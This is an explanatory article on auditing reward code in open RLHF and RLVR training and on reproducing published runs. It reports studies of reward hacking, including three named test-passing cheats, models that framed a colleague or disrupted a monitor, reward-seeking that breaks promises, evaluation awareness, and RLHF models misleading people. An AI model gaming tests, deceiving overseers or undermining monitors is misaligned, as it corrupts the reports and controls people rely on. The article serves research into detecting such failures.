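# Auditing the reward path in open-source RLHF and RLVR training, and reproducing its results

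## What the reward path is and how a reward can change on the way

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task and making the better-scored attempts more likely. Developers usually apply it to a language model after training the model to predict text and follow instructions. The model writes responses to a set of prompts, software assigns each response a number called the reward, and an optimizer uses the rewards to adjust the model's weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second neural network trained on people's judgments of which responses are better. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a program that checks the response, for example against the known answer to a math problem. In both methods, the reward passes through many pieces of code before it changes any weights, and a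 mistake in one of them does not necessarily crash the run.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes such a mistake at OpenAI. The team was training GPT-2, the company's language model at the time, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. Human labelers chose the best of four continuations and were instructed to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. While reorganizing the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, so training pushed the model towards whatever the labelers liked least. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit continuations, however innocuous the opening. The team was asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

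A flipped reward normally produces incoherent text. The reason lies in the quantity that the team's algorithm maximized:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here r is the score for response y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability of that response under the model in training, and ρ(y|x) is its probability under the original model. The second term is a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting from its starting point. Negating the whole expression would, by itself, reward the model for drifting away from natural language, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. On the most natural reading of the paper's short account, the two flips cancelled for that term, and the run in effect maximized −r − β log(π/ρ), which rewards negative sentiment in good English. For comparison, a sample from a model that the team trained with no KL penalty begins "! These These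 These sound flowed instantly". The paper suggests a remedy like the cord that any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull to stop the line. With such a mechanism, a labeler who saw bad output could have halted the training.

The output in that episode was too extreme for anyone to overlook the next morning. A fault that misjudged one answer format in twenty would not produce such obvious output. The reward path is all the code and data between a model's sampled output and the number that weights its update. The intended reward is the one that the paper, documentation or specification describes, and the applied reward is the one that enters the update. A silent deviation is a difference between the two that produces no error or warning.

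Finding the intended reward can take judgment. The loss formula that Ziegler and colleagues print for their reward model lacks a minus sign, so minimizing it as written would train the model to rank the labelers' favorites last. This is evidently a mistake in the write-up, since people preferred the finished models' continuations to the original model's by a wide margin. Someone comparing the code with the paper would still have to decide which is correct.

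### How scores become updates

The policy is the model being trained, and a rollout is one sampled attempt at a prompt, including any tool calls. The scorer is whatever turns a rollout into a number. In RLHF, it is a reward model. Ziegler and colleagues sampled responses from the original model, asked people to pick the best, and trained a reward model to predict those picks. They then trained the policy against the reward model's scores.

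RLVR replaces the reward model with a verifier. Lambert gives two examples in *Lecture 5* of a course on training language models. When a question asks for the sum of all primes below 20, a response earns a reward of 1 if the answer extracted from it equals 77. When a prompt requests a Fibonacci function, the response earns 1 if the code passes tests such as `fib(10) == 55`. Lambert adds that the clean division between RLHF and RLVR is mostly a teaching device, because current training mixes several kinds of reward. One run can therefore contain several reward paths that join partway.

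The algorithms are the same for both. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the textbook behind the course, reduces them to one relation, in which the change in the weights is proportional to a number multiplied by the direction that makes the sampled text more likely. The text becomes more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative. In most current methods the number is the advantage, which measures how much better a rollout scored than a baseline.

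Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in early RLHF, takes its baseline from an additional network that predicts the reward at each token. It also limits the size of each update. Once training has moved a token's probability in the desired direction by more than a set margin, commonly 10 to 20 percent, that token stops contributing to the gradient. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper, keeps the limit but drops the additional network. It samples several rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline.

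### From the prompt to a score

The question about primes shows how one rollout moves through TRL, a training library from Hugging Face. A row in the data set contains the prompt and, in another column, the reference answer, 77. If the reference is wrong, the policy will train on the wrong reward even if every later stage works perfectly. The trainer then samples a group of responses. A response that reaches the length limit stops there, possibly before giving an answer.

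Parsing comes next. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, TRL's documentation page for GRPO, includes a sample reward function that searches the response for `\boxed{...}`, the usual way of marking a final answer in math data sets, and extracts the text inside the braces. The function then scores the response, returning 1.0 if the extracted text is identical to the reference and 0.0 otherwise.

This works for 77 but fails for some other answers. The search pattern stops at the first closing brace, so it extracts `\frac{1` from `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`. That matches no sensible reference, and a correct response scores zero. A response with no box yields an empty string. If the data set contained a row with a blank reference, the empty string would match it, and every response to that row without a boxed answer would earn the full reward. Neither case raises an exception. The function is a teaching example,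 and TRL also supplies a ready-made `accuracy_reward`, but the example shows how a parser and a data set that each look reasonable can together produce unintended rewards.

### Where a user's reward function plugs in

TRL takes the reward through the `reward_funcs` argument, which can be a Python function, a reward model or a list of both. The trainer passes in the prompts, the responses and any other columns of the data set, and requires one number per response in return. Hugging Face's introductory script is only about a dozen lines long and trains a half-billion-parameter model in roughly a day on eight GPUs.

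If the user supplies several reward functions, the trainer adds up their results, with weights if the user sets them. A function can return `None` for rows it does not cover, and the trainer then leaves that function out of the sum for those rows. In the documentation's example, which mixes math and programming tasks, the data set labels programming tasks "code", but the reward function for them tests for "coding", so it returns `None` for every row. The math function also returns `None` for programming tasks, which leaves them with no reward. A trainer can detect rows with no reward, but a small formatting bonus, which DeepSeek-R1 and several other published recipes include, would give every row a number, and the policy would then train on programming tasks for their formatting alone.

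In verl, a library that became popular with the rise of RLVR, the user writes a function `compute_score(data_source, solution_str, ground_truth, extra_info)` and enters its location in the configuration. Ding's *Reward Loop*, a page of verl's documentation, explains that the library otherwise uses a default scoring function, so one missing setting can change the reward. In the code shown there, a custom function also takes precedence over a reward model, so a user who configures both gets the reward model's score only if the custom function requests it. If a rollout has several output sequences, verl's default reward managers consider only the last one, which suits single-answer tasks but may not suit multi-turn agents.

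Ding's page also contains two sample functions that send a response to another language model for grading. One of them converts the last line of the grader's reply into an integer and raises an exception if that line is not a number. The sample for GSM8K, a set of school math problems, does a similar conversion but catches any exception and returns a score of 0. This prevents an exception from stopping a long run, but it also marks a response as wrong whenever the grader's reply has an unexpected format, and the resulting 0 can't later be distinguished from any other.

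OpenRLHF separates quantities that other interfaces treat as one. The user's function, `reward_func(queries, prompts, labels)`, returns `rewards`, which are used to compute the advantage; `scores`, which the library uses to filter prompts; and `extra_logs`, which go to the dashboard. These can differ. A function could log plain accuracy while it trains the policy on accuracy minus a length penalty, and the dashboard curve would then not show the applied reward. OpenRLHF's template for the function uses random zeros and ones as placeholders, with a comment telling the user to replace them.

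Some libraries adjust the reward again after scoring, a step called shaping. OpenRLHF offers a truncation penalty for responses that hit the length limit. A coefficient between 0 and 1 multiplies their reward, and a negative coefficient replaces it. If correct answers score 1 and wrong answers score −1, as in Hugging Face's math example, a coefficient of 0.5 raises the reward for a truncated wrong answer from −1 to −0.5, even though each component works as documented. This sort of shaping dates back to the first uses of RLHF on language models. Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without a period between its 16th and 24th tokens, as a crude test of whether it ended in a complete sentence.

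### From the score to the advantage, the loss and the log

GRPO converts the rewards of one group into advantages with the formula

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

where r_i is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and the standard deviation run over the rollouts for the same prompt. Suppose the policy makes four attempts at a problem and the first two are correct. The verifier can err by rejecting a correct response, a false negative, or by accepting a wrong one, a false positive.

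| What the verifier does | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Judges all four correctly | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Rejects the second, a correct response | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Accepts the third, a wrong response | 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| Rejects both correct responses | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

With correct judgments, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are plus and minus 1. When the verifier wrongly rejects the second response, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.433. The second response now has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58, so the update makes it less likely even though it is correct.

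The error also affects rollouts that the verifier judged correctly. The one response that it still accepts gets an advantage of 1.73 instead of 1, so if the verifier recognizes only one way of writing an answer, the policy moves towards that way faster. The two wrong responses are still penalized, but less strongly. If the verifier rejects every correct response, the standard deviation of the group's rewards is zero. Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator so that the advantages are then zero, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. This affects hard problems in particular, where perhaps one attempt in the group succeeds and a single false negative removes the whole signal.

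These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of rollouts. Lambert's *Lecture 4*, from the same course, defines the GRPO advantage this way, but the code on a later slide calls PyTorch's `.std()`, which by default divides by one less than the number of rollouts. With four rollouts, the code gives ±0.87 in the first row of the table. Nothing reports this mismatch, but it is close to harmless because, for a given group size, it shrinks every advantage by the same factor and changes no signs.

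GRPO's normalization completely hides some other faults. Adding a constant to every reward in a group doesn't change the advantages, and doubling every reward changes them only slightly, because of the small constant in the denominator. Negating every reward, however, flips the sign of every advantage.

The loss multiplies each advantage by the log-probabilities of the rollout's tokens, with a minus sign in front because optimizers minimize. Lambert's lecture lists several bugs at this stage where "training runs but learns the wrong thing". The code may write the reward to the last position of a padded array instead of the last token the policy generated, or it may include the prompt's tokens in the loss. The update also depends on how the code averages over tokens and where it applies the KL penalty.

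Finally, the trainer logs summary statistics. TRL records the mean and standard deviation for each reward function, the weighted total, and the share of samples whose group all received the same reward. These statistics all describe the applied reward. If a verifier rejects correct fractions, the logged average starts too low and then rises as the policy learns to write decimals. So although a rising curve is good evidence that the optimizer works, it is weak evidence that the reward is the intended one.

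### Misspecified, exploited and misapplied rewards

Silent deviations are easy to confuse with two better-known problems. One is a badly chosen reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three reappearing targets. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players without completing the course. DeepMind (2020) classes the case as one of shaping, in which an intermediate reward changed which behavior was optimal. The software applied the misspecified reward exactly as written, so comparing the code with the specification would have found nothing wrong.

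A policy can also learn to exploit a reasonable reward, which is what reward hacking usually means. The 2019 OpenAI paper has a likely example in its work on summaries. Human judgment is a defensible standard for a good summary, and the labelers were told to penalize inaccuracy. Yet the models they liked best copied whole sentences from the source, 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news articles. Labelers preferred these models' summaries to human-written ones in 96 percent of comparisons for Reddit posts and 84 percent for news articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers in a hurry mainly checked for copying because it was quick to check. They also offered a more charitable explanation, that copying may be the easiest way to stay accurate.

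The sign flip made the code apply a different reward from the one in the design. An audit of the reward path looks for this kind of error. The sign flip belongs in neither group, because the team had chosen a sensible reward and the policy did not find a way around it.

Whether a reward is misspecified or misapplied depends on the written description it is compared with. Hugging Face introduces its string-matching function as a check on whether a response is correct, but according to a comment inside the function, it gives a reward only if the extracted content is the same as the reference. The function therefore gives zero to the answer "0.5" when the reference is the equivalent "1/2". That zero is a silent deviation from the introduction, but it is consistent with the comment, in which case the problem is a poor choice of rule.

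The line between misapplied and exploited rewards is also blurred because a policy can exploit a bug. One way to tell them apart is to run the scorer on a fixed set of responses whose correct scores are known. This test can reveal a misapplied reward before training starts, whereas exploitation appears only as training moves the policy towards responses that the scorer overrates. The blank reference answer described earlier would involve both problems, because the fault is in the data and the parser from the start, and a policy that occasionally omits its box will be rewarded for it and omit the box more often. False positives of this kind tend to spread during training, because each update makes the responses that trigger them more common. A false negative instead pushes the policy away from a correct answer, or towards another way of writing it that the verifier accepts.

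## What it takes to reproduce a published training run

Much of what outsiders know about early reward paths comes from people who tried to reproduce a published training run. They used different methods, each of which can reveal something different about the reward.

Rerunning the released code on the released data tests whether they produce the published result. The rerun repeats any faults in the reward code. If OpenAI had released its 2019 code with the flipped reward sign, a faithful rerun would have produced the same sexually explicit text. A match therefore shows that the release is complete, but it is little evidence about whether the code applies the intended reward. It also gives an auditor working code that can print the reward at every stage.

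Anyone reimplementing a method from its paper has to choose the details the paper omits. If the new version trains differently, at least one of those choices matters, and comparing the two programs can show which. Reimplementation is therefore the better way to find where code differs from its description.

Testing the claim on another model, or with another team's training software, shows whether the finding depends on the original set-up. If the results agree, that is strong evidence, because two separately written reward paths are unlikely to contain the same bug. If they differ, it is hard to tell why, since the model, data, reward and amount of training have usually all changed.

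### OpenAI's 2019 code, four years later

Ziegler and colleagues released the code for their 2019 experiments. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes how Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra rebuilt it in PyTorch. For comparison, they also ran the original code, which worked only on a machine with eight 32-gigabyte V100 GPUs. Only Amazon rented out such a machine, at about $31 an hour. Part of OpenAI's data was corrupt or missing, so they substituted similar data sets. On the two style tasks, positive sentiment and descriptive writing, the new code's learning curves nearly matched the original's.

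One of the differences they had to remove first was hard to see. To find it, they saved the prompts, responses and rewards from OpenAI's code and fed them to their own PyTorch version. With these inputs identical, any remaining difference had to arise in the update. After the first two epochs, the PyTorch version had moved the policy about six times as far as the original had, measured by an approximate KL divergence, and PPO's limit on update size took effect 4.4 times as often. The token whose probability rose most became 1.8 times as likely in the PyTorch version, compared with 1.2 times in the original.

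The cause was a constant in the Adam optimizer. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a small number ε, which keeps the divisor away from zero. TensorFlow, which OpenAI used, adds ε unchanged, while PyTorch in effect first multiplies it by √(1 − β₂ᵗ), where t is the step number and β₂ controls how quickly the running estimate changes. With the usual β₂ of 0.999, this factor is about 0.03 on the first step and approaches 1 over a few thousand steps. The same ε therefore produces larger early updates in PyTorch.

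The optimizer acts after scoring, but it affects later rewards because the KL penalty is part of the reward. The average change in log-probability was 1.7 times as large under PyTorch's Adam, and Huang, Liu and von Werra expected this to enlarge the next KL penalty by the same factor. Two runs with identical reward code and reward models can therefore train on different rewards from the second batch onwards. The smallest GPT-2 performed about equally well with either optimizer. With GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the KL divergence in one run reached 17.5, although the controller that adjusts the penalty had a target of 6.

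The team did not match the original results on summarization and left that task out of the reproduction. In a trial run, the reward rose, but the model did not develop the sentence-copying that Ziegler and colleagues had reported, and it seemed to overfit in some other way. One run took almost four days.

### Which token carries the score

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduces OpenAI's 2020 work by Stiennon and colleagues, which trained a model to summarize Reddit posts, and lists more than 20 details that the reproduction required. The team used Pythia, a family of open models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The two larger sizes outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries better than human-written ones nearly 80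 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 may be biased toward longer summaries, but the trained models also beat their supervised starting points when the team compared summaries of similar length.

Several of the details determine what reward a summary receives. The reward model reads the post and the summary and outputs a number after every token. Its training adjusts only the number at the end-of-sequence token, a special token that marks where a text stops, so the other numbers mean nothing. Huang and colleagues print them for a summary that finishes "leave me alone?":

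| Token | Output of the reward model |
|---|---|
| leave | −4.63 |
| me | −3.93 |
| alone | −1.83 |
| ? | 0.24 |
| end of sequence | 0.65 |

The score is 0.65. Code that reads one position too early gets 0.24, and code that reads two positions too early gets −1.83, both of which would look like normal rewards.

The code uses padding to find the right position. Responses in a batch differ in length, so the software fills up the shorter ones with padding tokens. The scoring code finds the first padding token and steps back by one. Many projects also use the end-of-sequence token as padding. The search would then stop at the end-of-sequence token, and stepping back would land one token too early, on the question mark. Sharing the token also causes a problem during supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning begins. The code leaves padding out of the loss, so it leaves out the end-of-sequence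 token as well, and the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues therefore advise using a separate padding token.

The two reproductions' descriptions of OpenAI's 2020 code differ by one token position. Huang, Liu and von Werra place the score at the token before the end of the sequence, while the 2024 paper places it at the end-of-sequence token. Either choice can work if the reward model is read at the same position in training and in use. If the positions differ, the policy trains on a meaningless score.

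The reward model has no valid output for a response that never produces an end-of-sequence token. Huang and colleagues suspect that the 2020 code gave such responses a fixed reward of −1, as the 2019 code did for responses missing a period, and they adopted that rule. Their trained models reliably end their summaries.

A fixed score of −1 penalizes unfinished summaries only if finished ones usually score higher, and reward model training doesn't ensure this. The loss is −log σ(r_c − r_r), where r_c and r_r are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses and σ is the logistic function. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the difference or the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary until someone sets it.

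OpenAI's 2019 code normalized the scores with a gain and a bias, so that samples from the original language model had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. On that scale, the −1 given for failing to stop is one standard deviation below the average sample. The 2024 reproduction shifts the scores so that human-written summaries average 0, but does not rescale them. Suppose a team copied the −1 but forgot the shift. The program would still run without an error. If the reward model gave finished summaries an average of 5, a summary that failed to stop would score six points below that average. If the average were −5, it would score four points above, and the policy would learn to ramble.

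Even with the correct shift, the problem remains for some prompts. For one post in Huang and colleagues' paper, the largest reward model gave −3.4 to a finished summary by the supervised 1-billion-parameter model and −1.7 to the human-written summary. Under that reward model, a response that never stopped would have earned a higher reward than either summary.

Another optional step, reward whitening, divides the rewards in each minibatch by their standard deviation. Huang and colleagues trained models with and without it. Whitening produced shorter summaries that GPT-3.5 rated lower, but the two versions performed about equally well at the same length. A reproduction that omitted whitening could therefore beat the original on the headline metric without producing better summaries.

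The smallest models failed, but the reward curve did not show it. In two of the four runs at 1 billion parameters, the KL divergence from the starting model rose to about 50 and 85. At the paper's penalty coefficient of 0.05, this subtracted 2.5 and 4.25 points from the reward, yet these runs had a higher total reward than the others. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20 percent of the time, and the policy had begun running words together without spaces. The reward model of that size agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40 percent of comparisons. The policy was probably exploiting a poor reward model rather than a bug in the code.

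### Reward hacking and misalignment on an open stack

Later attempts have tested findings about how reinforcement learning affects a model's wider behavior. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks in the company's training environments also became misaligned in unrelated tests. Nobody outside Anthropic could rerun the experiment, because the model and the environments are private. For *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute with open models and a modified version of TRL.

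The team trained two Olmo models (7 and 32 billion parameters) and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models (20 and 120 billion) on competitive programming problems. They deliberately designed the environment to accept three cheats. A program could return an object that compares equal to anything, exit with a success code before the tests ran, or add a file that changed the test report to "passed". In one condition, the prompt described the cheats and asked the model not to use them. In another, the team first fine-tuned the model on about 70,000 synthetic documents about the cheats and didn't mention them in the prompt.

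A response earned 1 point for putting its reasoning in the right tags and 4 more if it also passed the tests. The weights were meant to make test results matter most. But if the trainer normalizes rewards within each group, as GRPO does, rewards of 1, 1, 0, 0 produce the same advantages as 5, 5, 1, 1. In a group where no response passes, formatting alone then determines the update, and the smaller reward does not make the update smaller. Such groups were probably common early on, because the team had chosen problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5 percent of the time. The effect should fade once every response uses the tags, since the trainer skips groups whose rewards are all equal.

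With the cheats in the prompt, all four models learned to use them at most settings of the KL penalty. With only the synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat and both GPT-OSS models did not. The wider misalignment was uneven. Most of it came from one test in which the model can frame a colleague:

| Olmo model, after synthetic documents | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitor | Average misalignment score |
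|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, seed 1 | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| 7B, seed 2 | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| 32B, seed 1 | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| 32B, seed 2 | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

The team also trained control models in the same way with the cheats disabled. The 32B model's increase over its control was significant, but the 7B model's was less clear because its control had also drifted slightly towards misalignment.

A fault in the reward path can't easily explain why GPT-OSS did not learn to cheat from documents alone. The same models learned the cheats when the prompt described them, so the verifier evidently accepted the cheats. More likely, the models rarely tried a cheat without a hint in the prompt, so training had little to reinforce.

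The weaker misalignment is harder to explain. The three cheats were the same as Anthropic's, so the choice of cheats can't account for the gap. But Anthropic has not published the details of its environments, and its reward may have differed in other ways. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a greater variety of cheats might produce more misalignment, because a model can easily memorize so few. Their other hypotheses include model size and differences in earlier training. The KL penalty may also matter. In paired runs, the higher penalty led the model to write about solving the problem honestly while it cheated, and the team saw more misalignment without the penalty.

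Some of the gap may come from how misalignment was measured. The team found that Anthropic's original graders often marked confused or evasive answers from open models as misaligned, so it replaced them with a stricter one and dropped two of the six tests. Yet each average in the table above equals the sum of the four remaining rates divided by six, so the dropped tests apparently still count as zeros. Dividing by four would raise the first 7B run from 12.8 to 19.3 percent. The comparison between runs would stay the same, but the current averages are too low to compare directly with Anthropic's.

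The most extreme examples of misalignment came from a misconfiguration, in which models that had already trained on the documents also received the prompt describing the cheats. The team noticed the mistake and reported it as a third condition, in which all four models learned to cheat.

The release includes the environments, documents, hyperparameters and many of the trained models, but not the training code, which depends on internal infrastructure. Outsiders can therefore inspect how the scores are computed, but not exactly how the trainer turned them into model updates. In several long runs, the reward collapsed to nearly zero and the model then learned to cheat again, which the team could not explain. The cause could be a change in the model's behavior or a fault in the trainer, which one would look for in the unreleased code.

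### Reward-seeking in o3 and Olmo 3

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to aim at the grader's approval instead of the task. Models with either aim behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing, so the team changed what the model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on its own set of synthetic documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other the preferences are swapped. They then gave both copies a task that could be completed only by breaking a promise.

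It applied the method to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. A checkpoint from earlier in the run broke the promise 40 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 24 percent when they described one that rewards honesty. By a late checkpoint, the figures had diverged to 87 and 9 percent.

Outsiders can't repeat this on o3, but they can try it on Olmo 3, whose training data, checkpoints and evaluation tools are all public (Ai2, *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, 2026). *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reports such an attempt, made during the ARENA course on AI safety. It applied the method to Olmo checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and the effect did not replicate. The code, documents, fine-tuned weights and all evaluation outputs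 are public.

The reward path could plausibly explain this difference. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow because modeling the grader increases reward across many environments. It helps most where the grader's verdict departs from the instructions. If this happened often with o3's graders and rarely with Olmo's verifiers, learning about the grader would have increased Olmo's reward less, even with a similar algorithm. Olmo's prompts and verifiers are public, so anyone could estimate how often they diverge. OpenAI has not published the equivalent for o3.

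The result might equally reflect Olmo's size, a shorter course of reinforcement learning, or documents that changed its beliefs less. RLVR does affect how Olmo treats tests. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports that the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 differs from Olmo 3 only in having about three more weeks of RLVR, and that it remarks roughly twice as often that it may be under evaluation. Noticing a test differs from siding with a grader, but this finding makes it less likely that the training was too weak to change any behavior of this kind.

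Running vigji's pipeline on a model known to show the effect would help separate these explanations. Højmark and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS 120B, whose weights are public, and measured an average shift of 33 points towards the grader's preference. A version trained to hack rewards shifted by 86 points. If vigji's pipeline reproduced the 33-point shift on the unmodified model, its null result on Olmo would be more convincing.

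Negative results are common enough in this area that a single positive one deserves caution. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) reports another failed replication in the one setting it retried.

### A suspected fault in the inference engine

Most training systems use two programs to run the policy. A fast inference engine such as vLLM samples the responses, and the trainer recomputes their probabilities to calculate gradients. PPO and GRPO multiply each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability when it was sampled. Before the first update on a batch, this ratio should be exactly 1. If the two programs calculate probabilities differently, the ratio deviates from 1, and some tokens count for more or less than their reward warrants.

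A mismatch in temperature, the setting that controls how random sampling is, can cause this. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and scores one of them two units higher. That token has probability 0.88 at temperature 1 and 0.95 at temperature 0.7. If the engine samples at 0.7 and the trainer doesn't apply the temperature, the ratio starts at 0.93 even though the model hasn't been updated. In an informal test, Huang, Liu and von Werra found that omitting the temperature made the KL divergence rise too fast and hurt performance. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, has a similar effect, and both reproductions of OpenAI's work disable it.

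A developer of Prime Intellect's trainer, prime-rl, therefore had reason to suspect the engine when rewards fell after an upgrade to vLLM 0.10.2. In *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, a thread on vLLM's forum, the developer reported that an automatic test, a training run of about six minutes on two consumer GPUs, now produced worse reward curves. The new version had changed how it reports probabilities, calculating them after applying the temperature, penalties and any filtering of unlikely tokens. Previously, prime-rl had used its own patch to get them right after applying the temperature.

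This explanation fitted the symptoms, and others in the thread pursued it. The developer tested it by changing the new engine to report probabilities at the old point, but the reward curve did not improve. The fault was in prime-rl itself, in the code that loaded checkpoints under PyTorch 2.8. Disabling that code restored the rewards, and the developer apologized to the vLLM team for the false alarm.

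In this case, a fault elsewhere caused the drop and happened to coincide with the engine upgrade. The upgrade did change the engine, but that change didn't cause the drop. Only an experiment that reversed one change at a time could separate the two. This took little compute because the team was using a short test run. Without it, they might have met the same drop days into a large run, with many more changes to suspect.

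### What to fix and what to publish

A run manifest is a file that records everything needed to repeat a run. The cases above suggest what belongs in it:

| What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Code commit, with any local patches | A version number doesn't reveal that the team has modified the sampler or the trainer |
| Versions of the libraries and inference engine, and the type of GPU | The same optimizer setting produces different updates in TensorFlow and PyTorch |
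| Data, with checksums | Files decay or disappear, as part of OpenAI's did within four years |
| Reward code, weights and normalization constants | A fixed −1 can be a penalty or a bonus |
| Seeds and number of processes | The same seed gives different samples on a different number of GPUs |
| Text and score of every rollout | Nobody can check old scores with corrected code |

The entry on seeds needs to include the number of processes because training code can assign a different seed to each process. OpenAI's 2019 code gave each GPU a seed equal to the base seed plus 100,003 times the GPU's number, so that each would sample different responses. Huang, Liu and von Werra noticed that the code still shuffled the data with the same seed on every GPU, which they believe is a bug.

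A recorded seed does not guarantee an identical run. According to a reply in the vLLM thread, the engine's probabilities can vary slightly with how it batches requests. This can change a sampled token, which changes the rest of the response and, through its reward, the next update.

For this reason, running several seeds matters more in a reproduction than using the original one. In the 2024 summarization work, a team that trained only one 1-billion-parameter model would have had an even chance of getting one of the two failed runs. Results varied just as widely in the misalignment study. The 7B Olmo model framed a colleague in 65 percent of cases with one seed and 39 percent with the other after training on documents alone, and in 44 and 71 percent when the prompt also described the cheats. Within the two conditions, the seeds differ by 26 and 27 points, while the condition averages differ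 by less than 6. Likewise, if an auditor corrects a reward function, trains once more and gets a result 10 points better, the gain may come from variation between runs rather than the correction.

Rescoring saved rollouts avoids part of this problem because it involves no new training or randomness. An auditor can run the old and corrected reward functions on the same responses and count how many scores change. Huang, Liu and von Werra's discovery about Adam also relied on saved rollouts, and they published the prompts, responses and rewards they had saved from OpenAI's code.

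The text of the rollouts matters as much as the scores. *In open RLVR, improvement depends on the instrument* (2026) describes a small GRPO run on GSM8K that looks like a success, a failure or a reversal depending on how the answers are extracted and the responses sampled. According to the post, most open GRPO pipelines use one function for both the reward and the reported accuracy, so a fault in it distorts both in the same way. The study used one seed and a half-billion-parameter model, which is too little to rank the methods it compares, but the shared function is a problem at any model size. Anyone who has the full text can rescore the responses with an extractor that the policy never trained against.

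## What the scorer is given to read

An auditor can use a saved rollout to check an old score only if the rollout includes the text the scorer read. That text may differ from what the policy wrote, because the trainer decodes the policy's tokens, may truncate the text or remove parts of it, and adds the question and perhaps a reference answer before scoring. An error in any of these steps can cause a working scorer to return the wrong reward.

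Length limits are a common reason the scorer doesn't read the full text. Trainers usually set one limit for the prompt and another for the response. Truncation can remove the question from the end of a prompt or the instructions from the beginning. The scorer may also have its own limit. If the policy can write 4,000 tokens but the reward model accepts only 2,048, nothing past the cutoff affects the reward. The cut also removes the end-of-sequence token, where early RLHF code reads the score.

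Chat templates, the patterns of markers that show a model where each speaker's turn begins, cause other errors. If the policy and the reward model use different templates, the trainer has to replace the policy's markers with the reward model's. Some templates for reasoning models end the prompt with the tag that opens the reasoning, so the policy never writes that tag. A format reward that requires both the opening and closing tags in the response then gives every response zero.

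The trainer also has to match each reference answer to the right response. Suppose two questions have the answers 77 and 12, and the policy gives two correct responses to each. The responses arrive in the order 77, 77, 12, 12. If the code repeats the references in the order 77, 12, 77, 12, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1. For each question, GRPO then gives one correct response an advantage of +1 and the other an advantage of −1. This fault is harder to notice with yes-or-no questions, because a mismatched reference still agrees with a correct response about half the time.

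### Too little input: questions about a missing story

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., ICLR 2025) reported that RLHF made models better at convincing people that their answers were right without making the answers more accurate. Wen and colleagues presented this as an unintended result of standard training, unlike the results of experiments designed to produce deception.

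Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll originally planned to extend the work to AI feedback. They write in ICLR Blogposts that they ran the released code and at first reproduced the simulated result, in which the reward rose while accuracy slipped. Then they noticed that about 98 percent of a trained model's answers were the same letter, A in some runs and B in others. The supervised checkpoint released with the paper, from before reinforcement learning, already answered B 88.5 percent of the time. This led them to read the code closely.

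The main task came from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long stories. The policy was supposed to read a story, choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The paper used two reward models for this task, one trained on QuALITY itself and one trained on general human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. A second task used programming problems from a data set called APPS, with a reward based on the two easiest tests for each problem. The reviewers found faults in both tasks:

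| Task | Fault | What it encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, policy | The code cut the stories to fit a limit of 482 tokens | Guessing a letter and inventing quotations to support it |
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | Its input had the question, the answers and the argument, but no story, in both training and use | Arguments that sound like correct ones |
| QuALITY, general reward model | The code left out the story when it requested scores during PPO | The same |
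| APPS, prompt | The code cut problem descriptions at 384 tokens | Guessing at missing requirements |
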